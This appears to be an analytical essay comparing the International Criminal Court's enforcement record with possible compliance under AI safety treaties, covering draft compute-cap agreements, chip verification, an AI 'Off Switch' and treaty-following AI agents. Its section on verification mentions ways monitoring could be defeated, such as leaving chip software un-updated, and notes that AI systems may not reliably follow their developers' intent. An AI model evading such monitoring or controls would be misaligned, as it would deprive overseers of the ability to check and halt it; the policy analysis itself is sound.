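# What the enforcement record of international criminal courts suggests about compliance with AI safety treaties

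## What is being compared, and what would a forecast have to estimate?

International criminal courts try individuals for crimes such as genocide, and they depend on governments to find, arrest and hand over the accused. In an AI safety treaty, governments would limit the development of the most capable AI systems or set conditions on it. No such treaty is in force, so there is no record of how governments behave under one, but there are more than thirty years of evidence on how they behave when an international court asks them for something burdensome. The two cases are similar because an international body has rules but little capacity to enforce them itself. An AI treaty would probably also need governments to let inspectors in, give up evidence and act against people in their own territory who may be powerful or useful to them. The idea that the two cases are similar enough to support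 a forecast is a hypothesis, and it could be wrong.

### How the International Criminal Court works

The International Criminal Court (ICC, or "the Court"), in The Hague, is the only permanent court of its kind. A conference in Rome adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998, and the treaty took effect in 2002. The countries that have joined, called states parties, numbered 125 in September 2026, according to Quell (2026), *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. China, Russia and the United States have never joined.

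The Court's membership changes over time. Ukraine joined in 2025, and over the following year or so Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad all announced that they would leave. The governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger gave formal notice in June 2026, according to Amnesty International, and their withdrawal takes effect a year after that. Leaving does not cancel responsibility for earlier crimes. The Philippines left in 2019, but its former president Rodrigo Duterte was in the Court's custody by the end of 2025 over killings that prosecutors date to the years when the country was a member.

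The International Criminal Court can try people for four crimes, which the Rome Statute defines at length. Genocide means acts such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture or deportation, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious violations of the laws of armed conflict, such as deliberate attacks on hospitals. A leader commits the crime of aggression by planning or launching a war that manifestly violates the UN Charter.

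The Court may act on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes if the crime took place on a state party's territory or the suspect is a state party's national, so a citizen of a non-member can face a warrant. In 2023 the judges issued one for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, over the deportation of children from Ukraine, which had accepted the Court's jurisdiction years before it joined. But the Court cannot try a non-member's nationals for aggression unless the UN Security Council refers the matter. Just Security's *It's Not Too Late for States Parties to Fulfill the Promise* points out the odd result that the Court could pursue Putin for war crimes committed during the invasion of Ukraine but not for the invasion itself.

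A case can start in three ways. A state party can refer a situation to the Prosecutor, as 41 of them did over Ukraine in March 2022. The Security Council can refer one even if the country concerned has never joined the Court, as it did for Darfur, in Sudan, and for Libya. It does this under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every UN member. The Prosecutor can also act without a referral, but a panel of judges, the Pre-Trial Chamber, must then authorise the investigation.

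The Security Council can also suspend a case for twelve months at a time. *International Criminal Court (ICC) and the Pursuit of Global Justice* (Askarisirchi, 2025) traces this power to a compromise reached in 1998. The United States had wanted the Council to approve each investigation in advance, which would have let any of the five permanent members block a case with its veto. Under the compromise, a suspension needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members and no veto from a permanent member, so a single veto now allows an investigation to continue.

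Even when the Court has jurisdiction, the rule of complementarity requires it to leave a case alone if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. Signs of unwillingness include proceedings meant to shield the suspect and unjustified delays. A state counts as unable when its justice system has collapsed so far that it cannot obtain the accused or the evidence.

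Askarisirchi gives the case of Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, son of Libya's former ruler, as an abuse of this rule. Libya insisted on trying him itself, and in 2017 he was released under an amnesty law. But Askarisirchi also notes that the Court's judges had rejected Libya's challenge and kept their warrant in force. The failure was in surrender, since the Court had won the argument over who should try him but still did not get him.

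Part 9 of the Rome Statute requires states parties to "cooperate fully" with the Court's investigations and prosecutions, and to have procedures in national law that allow them to do so. They must arrest and surrender suspects at the Court's request. They must also help by locating people, taking testimony, carrying out searches, producing official records, protecting witnesses, and freezing assets. A state may refuse to produce documents or disclose evidence that bears on its national security, an exception likely to interest anyone thinking about advanced AI.

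When a state refuses to cooperate with the International Criminal Court, Article 87 of the Rome Statute allows the judges to find that it has failed to comply and to refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, the members' governing body, or to the Security Council if the Council sent the case. The article sets no penalty, and the Assembly's resolutions are not binding, as Askarisirchi stresses. The court acknowledges in its public guide, *The crimes*, that it has no police force and relies on countries to make arrests, transfer suspects, freeze assets and carry out sentences. It cannot hold a trial unless someone brings the accused to The Hague.

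The ad hoc tribunals were temporary courts that the UN Security Council set up for the former Yugoslavia (the ICTY, 1993 to 2017) and Rwanda (the ICTR, 1994 to 2015). The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that their jurisdiction bound all states, whether or not they agreed, because the Council created them under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council's resolution on the Yugoslav tribunal ordered every state to "cooperate fully" with it. States' duties to the ICC, by contrast, rest mainly on consent.

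### Pearce's argument for studying the Court

Oscar Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* gives designers of AI treaties a reason to study international criminal courts. Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University's College of Law, considers a treaty that would halt the race towards very powerful AI, perhaps by capping compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. People who think about enforcing such a treaty tend to turn to arms control and to bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Pearce thinks this analogy is incomplete. Private companies are likely to do most of the work on advanced AI, so a compute cap would have to reach companies and individual researchers as well as governments. The ICC is the leading international mechanism for enforcing duties on persons rather than states.

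He would borrow complementarity as a ready-made division of labour in which the home government acts first and the international body steps in if it doesn't. He would also study Part 9, because a forbidden training run might involve a company in one country, engineers in another and a data centre in a third, and an enforcer that cannot compel help from all of them would be "toothless". He is also concerned about what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company does its forbidden development where rules are weak and profits from the result where they are strong, while no single national regulator can review its activities in every country. Finally, he thinks treaty designers could learn what to expect from the Court's political quarrels over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy.

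Pearce qualifies the comparison in several ways. He does not present the ICC as best practice. He notes that it prosecutes individuals, while an AI treaty would mostly concern corporations, and that the crimes it tries may reasonably strike people as far more heinous than building too large a model. He thinks states are unlikely ever to put AI development under an international criminal court. He also assumes for the sake of argument that states have agreed to a treaty, setting aside whether they would.

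These are sensible, but the part about Part 9 of the Rome Statute has a further difficulty. Pearce wants a mechanism that compels third parties to cooperate, whereas Part 9 imposes a demanding duty to cooperate and responds to a refusal only with a finding of non-compliance and a referral. Whether the duty alone is worth much depends on what governments have done in response to it, which can't be settled from the statute's text.

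His argument is also about what design to copy, not how well the copy would work. For predicting how well it would work, the important feature of the ICC may be one that weakens his reason for choosing it. The Court's rules apply to persons, but its requests go to governments. Its record is therefore mostly evidence of how often governments hand over a person or a document when an outside body asks. A forecast for an AI agreement aimed at companies would have to estimate exactly that.

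### Participation, depth, compliance and enforcement

The question of whether a treaty "works" combines four others: who joins (participation), how much the treaty makes members change what they would otherwise have done (depth), whether members do what it requires (compliance), and what others do to them when they don't (enforcement).

A treaty can have high compliance and achieve almost nothing. The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. The nuclear powers could already hide missiles in submarines, which the treaty does not restrict, so they gave up little by signing. As far as anyone knows, they have complied, but that does not show they would comply with a treaty that banned missile submarines.

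The same problem arises with the Rome Statute. If no suspect ever visits a member state and nobody accuses its citizens, the duty to arrest requires nothing of it, and its clean record is no evidence that it would make a difficult arrest. In 2024 Putin visited Mongolia, a state party that borders Russia. The same duty required Mongolia to arrest a powerful neighbour's president, and it let him leave. Counting how many of the 125 members have ever broken the duty would make compliance look high. To be informative, the count should include only the occasions when a state had strong reasons not to make the arrest.

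Treaties that demand more also tend to attract fewer members, because governments have more reason to stay out. An AI agreement that only required developers to publish safety policies might attract nearly every government, while one that closed data centres would probably attract fewer. A forecast of compliance with an AI treaty therefore has to specify what the treaty requires.

### The five steps of enforcement

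Suppose a treaty does ask for something costly, and someone breaks it. For enforcement to succeed, five things have to happen.

1. The rule binds the violator. A state that never joined, or that negotiated an exemption, has broken nothing.
2. Someone detects the breach, with evidence good enough to act on.
3. An institution opens a case. It may know of a breach and still lack the authority, the votes or the nerve to proceed.
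4. Someone carries out the measure, whether that is an arrest, a fine, or the shutdown of a data centre.
5. The institution survives retaliation from the violator and the violator's friends.

The ICC is now going through the fifth step, which is easy to forget. In July 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to press members to withdraw and to sanction organisations that work with the Court. The American government had already sanctioned about a dozen of the Court's staff in retaliation for warrants against Israeli leaders and investigations of US personnel in Afghanistan. Quell reports that Chad's government described a call on July 23 in which a US official asked it to reconsider its membership. Four days later Chad said it would leave. The leadership of the Court's governing body has protested against sanctions on the Court as an institution, on top of those on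 its officials, in the International Criminal Court's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*.

Because each step depends on the ones before it, the chance of the whole is a product:

P(enforced) = P(bound) × P(detected, if bound) × P(case opened, if detected) × P(carried out, if opened) × P(institution survives, if carried out)

In a hypothetical chain of five steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time, all five succeed in about 33 per cent of cases. If four steps succeed 95 per cent of the time and one succeeds 10 per cent of the time, all five succeed in about 8 per cent of cases, and perfecting the four good steps would raise that only to 10 per cent. Spending on excellent detection therefore achieves very little if nobody will carry out the measure.

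The product describes what happens after a breach, not how many breaches there will be. Governments may keep a treaty even when they could safely break it, because it suits them or because they fear that others would stop keeping it too. A forecast has to estimate both how often parties would want to cheat and what would happen when they cheated.

### What a past record can contribute

Forecasters often start with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, and adjust it for what is special about the case at hand. This helps because people can easily imagine a treaty working or collapsing, and how vividly they imagine an outcome is a poor guide to how likely it is.

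Even a simple base rate requires choices about what to count. The University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court* counts more than 60 arrest warrants and, as of early 2026, 32 people still at large, which suggests a rate of roughly half. Just Security reported in 2025 that a majority of the warrants had not been carried out. The two need not conflict, because some people leave the at-large list without being arrested. Mohammed Deif, a commander of the armed group Hamas, was already dead when the Court issued its warrant for him. The rate also depends on what counts as success. The Court issued a warrant for the militia leader Bosco Ntaganda in 2006, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a state party, refused to arrest him, and he became a general in its army. In 2013 he turned himself in at the US embassy in Rwanda. He counts as a success if the question is whether suspects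 eventually face trial, but as a failure if it is whether governments obey the Court, which is the question that matters for an AI treaty.

The larger danger is choosing the wrong comparison class, meaning the set of cases treated as similar. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a court's cases involve suspects with weak protectors, where each of the five steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and half involve suspects with strong protectors, where each succeeds 10 per cent of the time. All five steps succeed in about 59 per cent of the weak-protector cases and in almost none of the strong-protector ones. The pooled success rate is about 30 per cent, which fits neither group, and applying it to a powerful state would greatly overestimate the chance of success.

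The ICC's dealings with the strongest states seem a plausible reference class for an AI treaty, and a discouraging one, because the companies that build the most capable AI systems are mostly in the United States and China, and neither country belongs to the Court. But those states never accepted the Court's authority, whereas an AI agreement worth having would be one they had signed, presumably because they wanted something from it. Arms control treaties between rivals might therefore be a closer match. The ad hoc tribunals, which had a much better arrest record than the ICC, suggest yet another estimate. It seems unwise to pick one class at the outset. The choice matters little if several plausible classes give similar estimates. If the estimates differ widely, the forecast depends on which features of the AI case one thinks are decisive, and its range should be wide.

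## What would an AI safety agreement ask of states, and how would it be enforced?

The terms of an AI safety agreement would partly determine which past cases it resembles. By December 2026 governments had written down very little about such terms, and most of the detail comes from draft treaties by researchers.

### What governments and companies have agreed so far

The closest thing to an AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted in 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. States that ratify it must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, so it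 hardly touches the training of powerful new models. Parties report periodically to a conference of all parties and settle disputes by negotiation. The convention sets no penalty for a breach.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text asks the companies for "four layers of controls", including outside checks and independent board-level supervision, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump described it as "morally binding", but according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, it creates no legally binding rules. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the future "laws or regulations" that the text vaguely mentions. Reuters reported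 in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadline makes inaction easier to notice. But the accord is between an American president and American companies, and no foreign government could invoke it.

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but that Washington at first issued no matching statement. Axios reported that the US government announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after another summit in September. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the two governments could share information about emerging threats and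 the best ways to detect dangerous capabilities in AI systems. No published rule requires either government to attend the talks or report an incident.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included it.

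None of this gets past the first of the five steps of enforcement, because no international rule on developing the most capable AI binds the United States or China.

### Four drafts and their enforcement clauses

Researchers have gone much further. Most of their drafts limit compute because it is easier to measure than danger. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train it, counted in FLOPs. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

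*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023, whose thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk", and an American executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶ for its reporting requirements. An agreement with a threshold near the low end of the proposed range would therefore cover many more developers than either of these.

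*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that governments prohibit any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, civilian or military. The proposal sets no penalty for breaking the cap. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. Each government would report the size and location of its own large stocks of advanced chips and rehearse an emergency plan for stopping a training run. A government that suspected an individual or group of building a highly dangerous system would tell the UN Security Council.

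The draft provides no further enforcement. The United States and China can each veto Council action, so the Council could act only against someone neither wished to protect. Because the clause concerns individuals and groups, it also fits a rogue company better than a government that cheats. Parties would have to report suspected violations, but the draft gives nobody the power to rule on these reports and leaves verification to an agency that the parties would negotiate later. The Rome Statute, though weak, lets judges find that a state has broken its duty. Miotti's treaty would take effect once any two countries had ratified it, and a party could leave on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

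Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let developers keep building AI systems above a compute threshold if they submitted to rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Someone else would have to enforce the pause, because an institute in one country cannot shut down a data centre in another.

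The institutes would also need grounds for a pause. Scholefield and colleagues report that the science of testing models is immature, and that Britain's institute does not think its tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since a model can answer biology questions well and still be little help to a novice who wants to make a weapon. If the institutes had to prove danger, a government protecting its leading company could use that uncertainty to delay a pause for a long time. If the developer had to prove safety, as Miotti and Wasil argue elsewhere that it should, the institutes could pause almost anything, and governments would have more reason not to join.

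**A ban backed by force.** The most detailed and by far the harshest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every cognitive task, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is below what leading developers were using almost two years ago. The coalition would also ban research into more efficient algorithms, because developers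 could otherwise make AI more capable without using more compute.

Pearce worried about a forbidden training run in which the company, its engineers and its data centre are in three different countries. Scher and colleagues discuss almost the same case and would make each government responsible for stopping whatever part of the work happens in its jurisdiction. Every party would set up an agency to penalise researchers who broke the ban. This somewhat resembles the International Criminal Court's principle of complementarity, under which states have the first responsibility to prosecute, except that no international court would step in if they failed to. In a footnote, they suggest that parties might explore extending the Rome Statute's definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek to build superintelligence at everyone else's expense. An agreement that did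 this would face the same difficulty as the court in getting suspects arrested.

If one government suspected another of a violation, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council could then call an inspection, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

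The Executive Council's first members would be the United States and China, and the council would have to approve inspections by consensus. On a plain reading, either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the inspection clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own council votes to stop it.

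Protective Actions offer a way round the veto. Any party with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could act alone, as a last resort, by sabotaging computers, seizing chips or destroying facilities. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. This might work against a small country, but using it against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from the same institute, considers a world in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and rates its risk of war as high.

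The clause also has a legal problem. A country outside the agreement is not bound by it, and the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, including pre-emptive action, but other governments would surely dispute whether self-defence covers force against a data centre that has not been used in an attack.

A milder sanction in the draft looks easier to use. Only parties could own or operate AI chips in dangerous quantities, and the coalition would deny such quantities to everyone else. A supplier can withhold chips simply by not selling them, whereas the Court needs a reluctant government to hand over a suspect for trial. Inducements work similarly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the international bodies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons offer members help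 with peaceful uses of the technology, and that an AI agreement could do the same. Neither the threat nor the offer would have much influence on a country that makes its own chips.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China agree on a compute limit but that no signatory can halt another's training. Governments would therefore comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke then considers how such an agreement should end. None of the eight treaty regimes Finke surveyed sets criteria for its own termination, and they mostly cover withdrawal by a single country.

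Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice when an outsider started building one could be free of the limit by the time the data centre opened. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing to speed up.

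Any fixed compute cap also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP to reach at the start of a five-year agreement would take about 4 × 10²¹ at the end, which is too little to require monitoring under their draft. This is a large part of their case for banning research on algorithms. Miotti would instead have the parties review the thresholds at least once a year.

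| Draft | What triggers action | Who decides | What follows a breach | How it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, or any human-level AI | Each government; suspected cases go to the Security Council | No set penalty | Yearly review of thresholds; exit on six months' notice |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | Network of AI safety institutes | Pause in development | Meant to adapt to new research |
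| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, banned research, hidden chips | Executive Council led by the US and China; any party as a last resort | Extra monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, sabotage or force | Limits last until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| Finke | Training above an agreed limit | No central enforcer assumed | Mainly loss of reputation | Five-year term; exit on four months' notice |

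### How anyone would check

All of these drafts depend on governments finding out what other countries are doing with their chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. As an invented example, a country could replace "we develop AI responsibly" with "nobody trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP at this site last year."

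Chips are the easiest place to start. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Finding the chips that companies and governments already own would take more work. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, intelligence and inspections. They think voluntary declarations would fail because the American and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They also want to protect whistleblowers by cancelling any contract that would silence them and offering them asylum abroad.

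The draft would require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The limit is low enough that a cluster of that size, running continuously, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters together would take about a week, so the draft treats separate groups of chips as one cluster if a fast network connects them.

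Knowing where chips are does not show how they are being used, because the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The methods in other proposals fit fairly well under those headings.

Overseeing an agreement would require human inspectors. An article in War on the Rocks observes that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require owners to produce logs of how their data centres had been used. Logs can be false, so inspectors would also have to examine the machines. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

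Proof relies on evidence that a developer would find very hard to fake. In one version, the developer records a digital fingerprint of the model at regular intervals during training. An inspector later repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training and checks whether the results match the fingerprints. If the developer falsified 20 out of 1,000 stretches, an inspector who repeats 100 has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The check takes a tenth of the original computation, but the inspector, or a machine that both sides trust, has to handle the developer's data and code. It also does not help with undeclared chips.

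Infrastructure-based methods would build compliance checks into the equipment. War on the Rocks describes chips that could use cryptography to attest to how they had been used without revealing secret details of the training. Finke mentions schemes that go further, in which signatories hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt a rival's development by withholding them. Such schemes would make it possible to carry out a measure in a country that refuses to cooperate, a problem no international court has solved. But they would also let a rival shut down an industry, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept that soon.

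Shih and colleagues say that these mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. Governments could probably begin tracking new chips, watching large known data centres and sending in inspectors fairly quickly, because these measures depend more on permission than on new technology. The newer techniques will take longer. Scher and colleagues say that remote attestation is at an early stage, and that an owner whose chips nobody had located could defeat it by not updating the chips' software. The coalition they propose would also still have to develop tamper-resistant controls for the chips.

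Unfortunately, the methods closest to ready are also the most intrusive, and governments have refused intrusion before. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification. Better verification technology might therefore make an agreement possible as well as easier to enforce. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to monitor and halt AI development, which they call an "Off Switch", before there is any consensus on using it.

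A ban on research would be harder to check than a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and inspectors could interview many of them. But they concede that a few people working on a different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

Their plan also depends on stopping before a model exists that can do catastrophic harm or much of the work of AI research. After that, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people run models, which would take more invasive measures. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing "automated AI development", so they evidently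 do not regard this problem as remote.

### Building AI agents that obey treaties

Another proposal is to build compliance into the AI. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies this idea to AI agents, which are systems that can carry out complicated tasks on their own, and in particular to those that governments use. A treaty-following agent would generally obey its government but refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. If a treaty forbade attacks on power grids and an official told the agent to disable a neighbouring country's grid, the agent would check the instruction against the treaty and decline. This would make violations rarer, with the five steps of enforcement as a fallback.

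The proposal appeals to governments because it might let them reassure one another while revealing less. To check compliance in the ordinary way, a rival would have to watch what a government tells its AI agents to do, which could reveal military and commercial secrets. Under the proposal, the rival would instead want assurance about how the agents were built. The proposal also extends developers' existing practice of training models to follow written principles. Scale AI, for example, has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war.

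Treaties are often vague, so an AI agent would have to interpret them. It could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main treaty on how to read treaties, or the parties could write special rules and appoint arbitrators. Someone would also have to be responsible for an agent's mistakes, and *Treaty-Following AI* favours treating the agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it. The article does not cover agents used by private companies, although companies develop most advanced AI.

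The technical difficulties seem more serious. Scher and colleagues argue that today's training methods do not produce AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend, so an agent cannot be trusted to follow a treaty. Even if developers solved that problem, a rival would need proof that the agent in use was the one it had examined, and that the government had no unrestricted agent elsewhere. Providing that proof would require the same proof-based and infrastructure-based methods that are not yet ready for a compute limit. The proposal is also better suited to rules about what AI agents do than to rules about building new models, because a government determined to exceed a compute cap could have its own engineers start the training run.

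## Who decides which crimes are investigated?

Detecting a breach achieves little until someone with the authority to open a case chooses to do so. At the International Criminal Court, governments, the Prosecutor and the judges share this authority.

### The Security Council's referrals

The Security Council has referred only two situations to the International Criminal Court. It referred Darfur on 31 March 2005, two months after a UN commission of inquiry recommended it. Eleven members voted in favour, and the United States, China, Brazil and Algeria abstained. American officials disliked the Court and had wanted a separate tribunal, while China preferred to leave the trials to Sudanese judges. The Council referred Libya unanimously on 26 February 2011, less than two weeks after the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began. Five of the states that voted for the Libyan referral (China, India,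 Lebanon, Russia and the United States) had never joined the Court. Gaddafi had few allies left by then, and even Libya's diplomats at the UN supported the referral.

Both resolutions exempted people sent by countries outside the Court to operations that the Council had authorised in Sudan or Libya. Only their own country could try them for what they did there. Three weeks after the Libyan referral, the Council authorised the air campaign that NATO went on to lead. If an American pilot and a French pilot had committed the same war crime in that campaign, the Court could have tried only the French one, because France is a member and the United States is not. Brazil gave the exemption as its reason for abstaining on Darfur.

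The Council also declined to pay. The Rome Statute allows for UN money when the Council refers a case to the Court, but both resolutions left the cost to the Court's members and voluntary donors. The United States, China and Russia could therefore ask for an investigation that cost them nothing and exempted their own personnel. The Darfur investigation is still running. The Prosecutor's office briefed the Council on it in January and July 2025, according to the ICC's *Report on the activities of the International Criminal Court* (2025), and the first judgment came that October, twenty years after the referral. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, reports that the deputy prosecutor had to brief the Council by video in January 2026 because the United States had not given her a visa.

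In May 2014 France proposed a third referral, for Syria. Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members voted for it, two more than had voted for the Darfur referral, but Russia and China vetoed it. The United States voted for the draft, which had the same exemption for personnel from countries outside the court. Russia's ambassador argued that the Libyan referral had only inflamed the war there. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, later created a body that collects evidence on Syria for use in national courts but cannot try anyone itself.

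The number of vetoes understates the veto's effect, because governments rarely propose a referral they expect to lose. UN investigators recommended that the Security Council refer North Korea in 2014, Myanmar in 2018 and Yemen in 2020. The General Assembly also voted 116 to 20 to encourage the Council to consider referring North Korea. The Council never voted on any of these referrals. China would probably have protected North Korea and Myanmar, and the Saudi-led coalition accused of bombing civilians in Yemen had American and British support.

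### The Prosecutor's choices in Afghanistan

The Prosecutor can begin an investigation without a referral but has to be selective. Völkerrechtsblog's *High-Profile Targets, Empty Courtrooms* (2026) puts the office's 2026 budget at about €63 million. Divided evenly, that would be about €4 million for each of the 16 situations then before the Court, some of which cover entire wars.

Afghanistan joined the Court in 2003, so Americans could face charges for later crimes there. Prosecutors began a preliminary inquiry in 2006, and in November 2017 they asked the judges to authorise a full investigation. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Splitting the ICC's Afghanistan Investigation* (2026), the request covered the Taliban and its affiliates, Afghan government forces, and the American armed forces and Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). *ICC separates Taliban probe from US case* (Brezar, 2026) reports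 that the allegations against Americans mainly concern the abuse of detainees by military interrogators and at CIA sites such as the Salt Pit, north of Kabul. A US Senate committee reported in 2014 that the CIA had subjected detainees to waterboarding and sleep deprivation. The Justice Department responded that it would open no new criminal investigations, so it would have been hard to argue under complementarity that American prosecutors were dealing with the allegations.

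In April 2019 the judges refused the request. They accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe that crimes had occurred, but thought that governments were unlikely to cooperate. JURIST's *ICC rules Afghanistan investigation may proceed after two-year hiatus* (2022) quotes their conclusion that an investigation "would not serve the interests of justice". Senior American officials had repeatedly attacked the Court before the refusal. Amnesty International's *ICC refuses to authorize investigation caving into USA threats* (2019) quotes one of its officials predicting that people would see the decision as a "craven capitulation". In March 2020 the Court's appeal judges overturned the refusal and authorised the investigation.

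Later that month the Afghan government asked the Court to let it investigate instead. By the time a new Prosecutor, Karim Khan, sought to resume the case in September 2021, the Taliban had taken Kabul. Khan announced that his office would focus on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, and would "deprioritise" the alleged crimes of Americans and of the former Afghan government's forces. One reason he gave was that the Taliban and Islamic State had committed the "worst crimes", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2022) reported. ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026) reports another, the difficulty of obtaining evidence.

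The first reason is sound, since those groups killed far more civilians than American interrogators did. The second is more troubling, because it means a government could lower its chance of facing charges by refusing to help. The American government holds much of the evidence about CIA detention and had no intention of sharing it. An inspectorate for an AI agreement could easily create the same problem. If it focused on the cases it could prove, it would mostly pursue governments that had let inspectors in.

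The choices of other governments also mattered. In November 2024 Chile, Costa Rica, Spain, France, Luxembourg and Mexico asked the Prosecutor to consider Taliban crimes against women and girls committed since 2021. No government referred the allegations against Americans. Prosecutors sought warrants only for Taliban leaders in the Afghan investigation, according to the ICC's *Decision closing the situation in the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan* (2026), and the judges issued four.

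### The closure of November 2026

On 15 July 2026 the judges ordered prosecutors to open a separate investigation into Taliban crimes since the takeover, if the prosecutors still thought the legal test was met. Once it was open, the judges moved the four warrants into the new investigation, and on 12 November they closed the original one. Reuters' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026) reported that the closure ended the inquiry into Islamic State and the American line of inquiry, which had been dormant since 2021. The judges cited "significant limitations to the Prosecution's ability to conduct its investigations and secure evidence", without elaborating.

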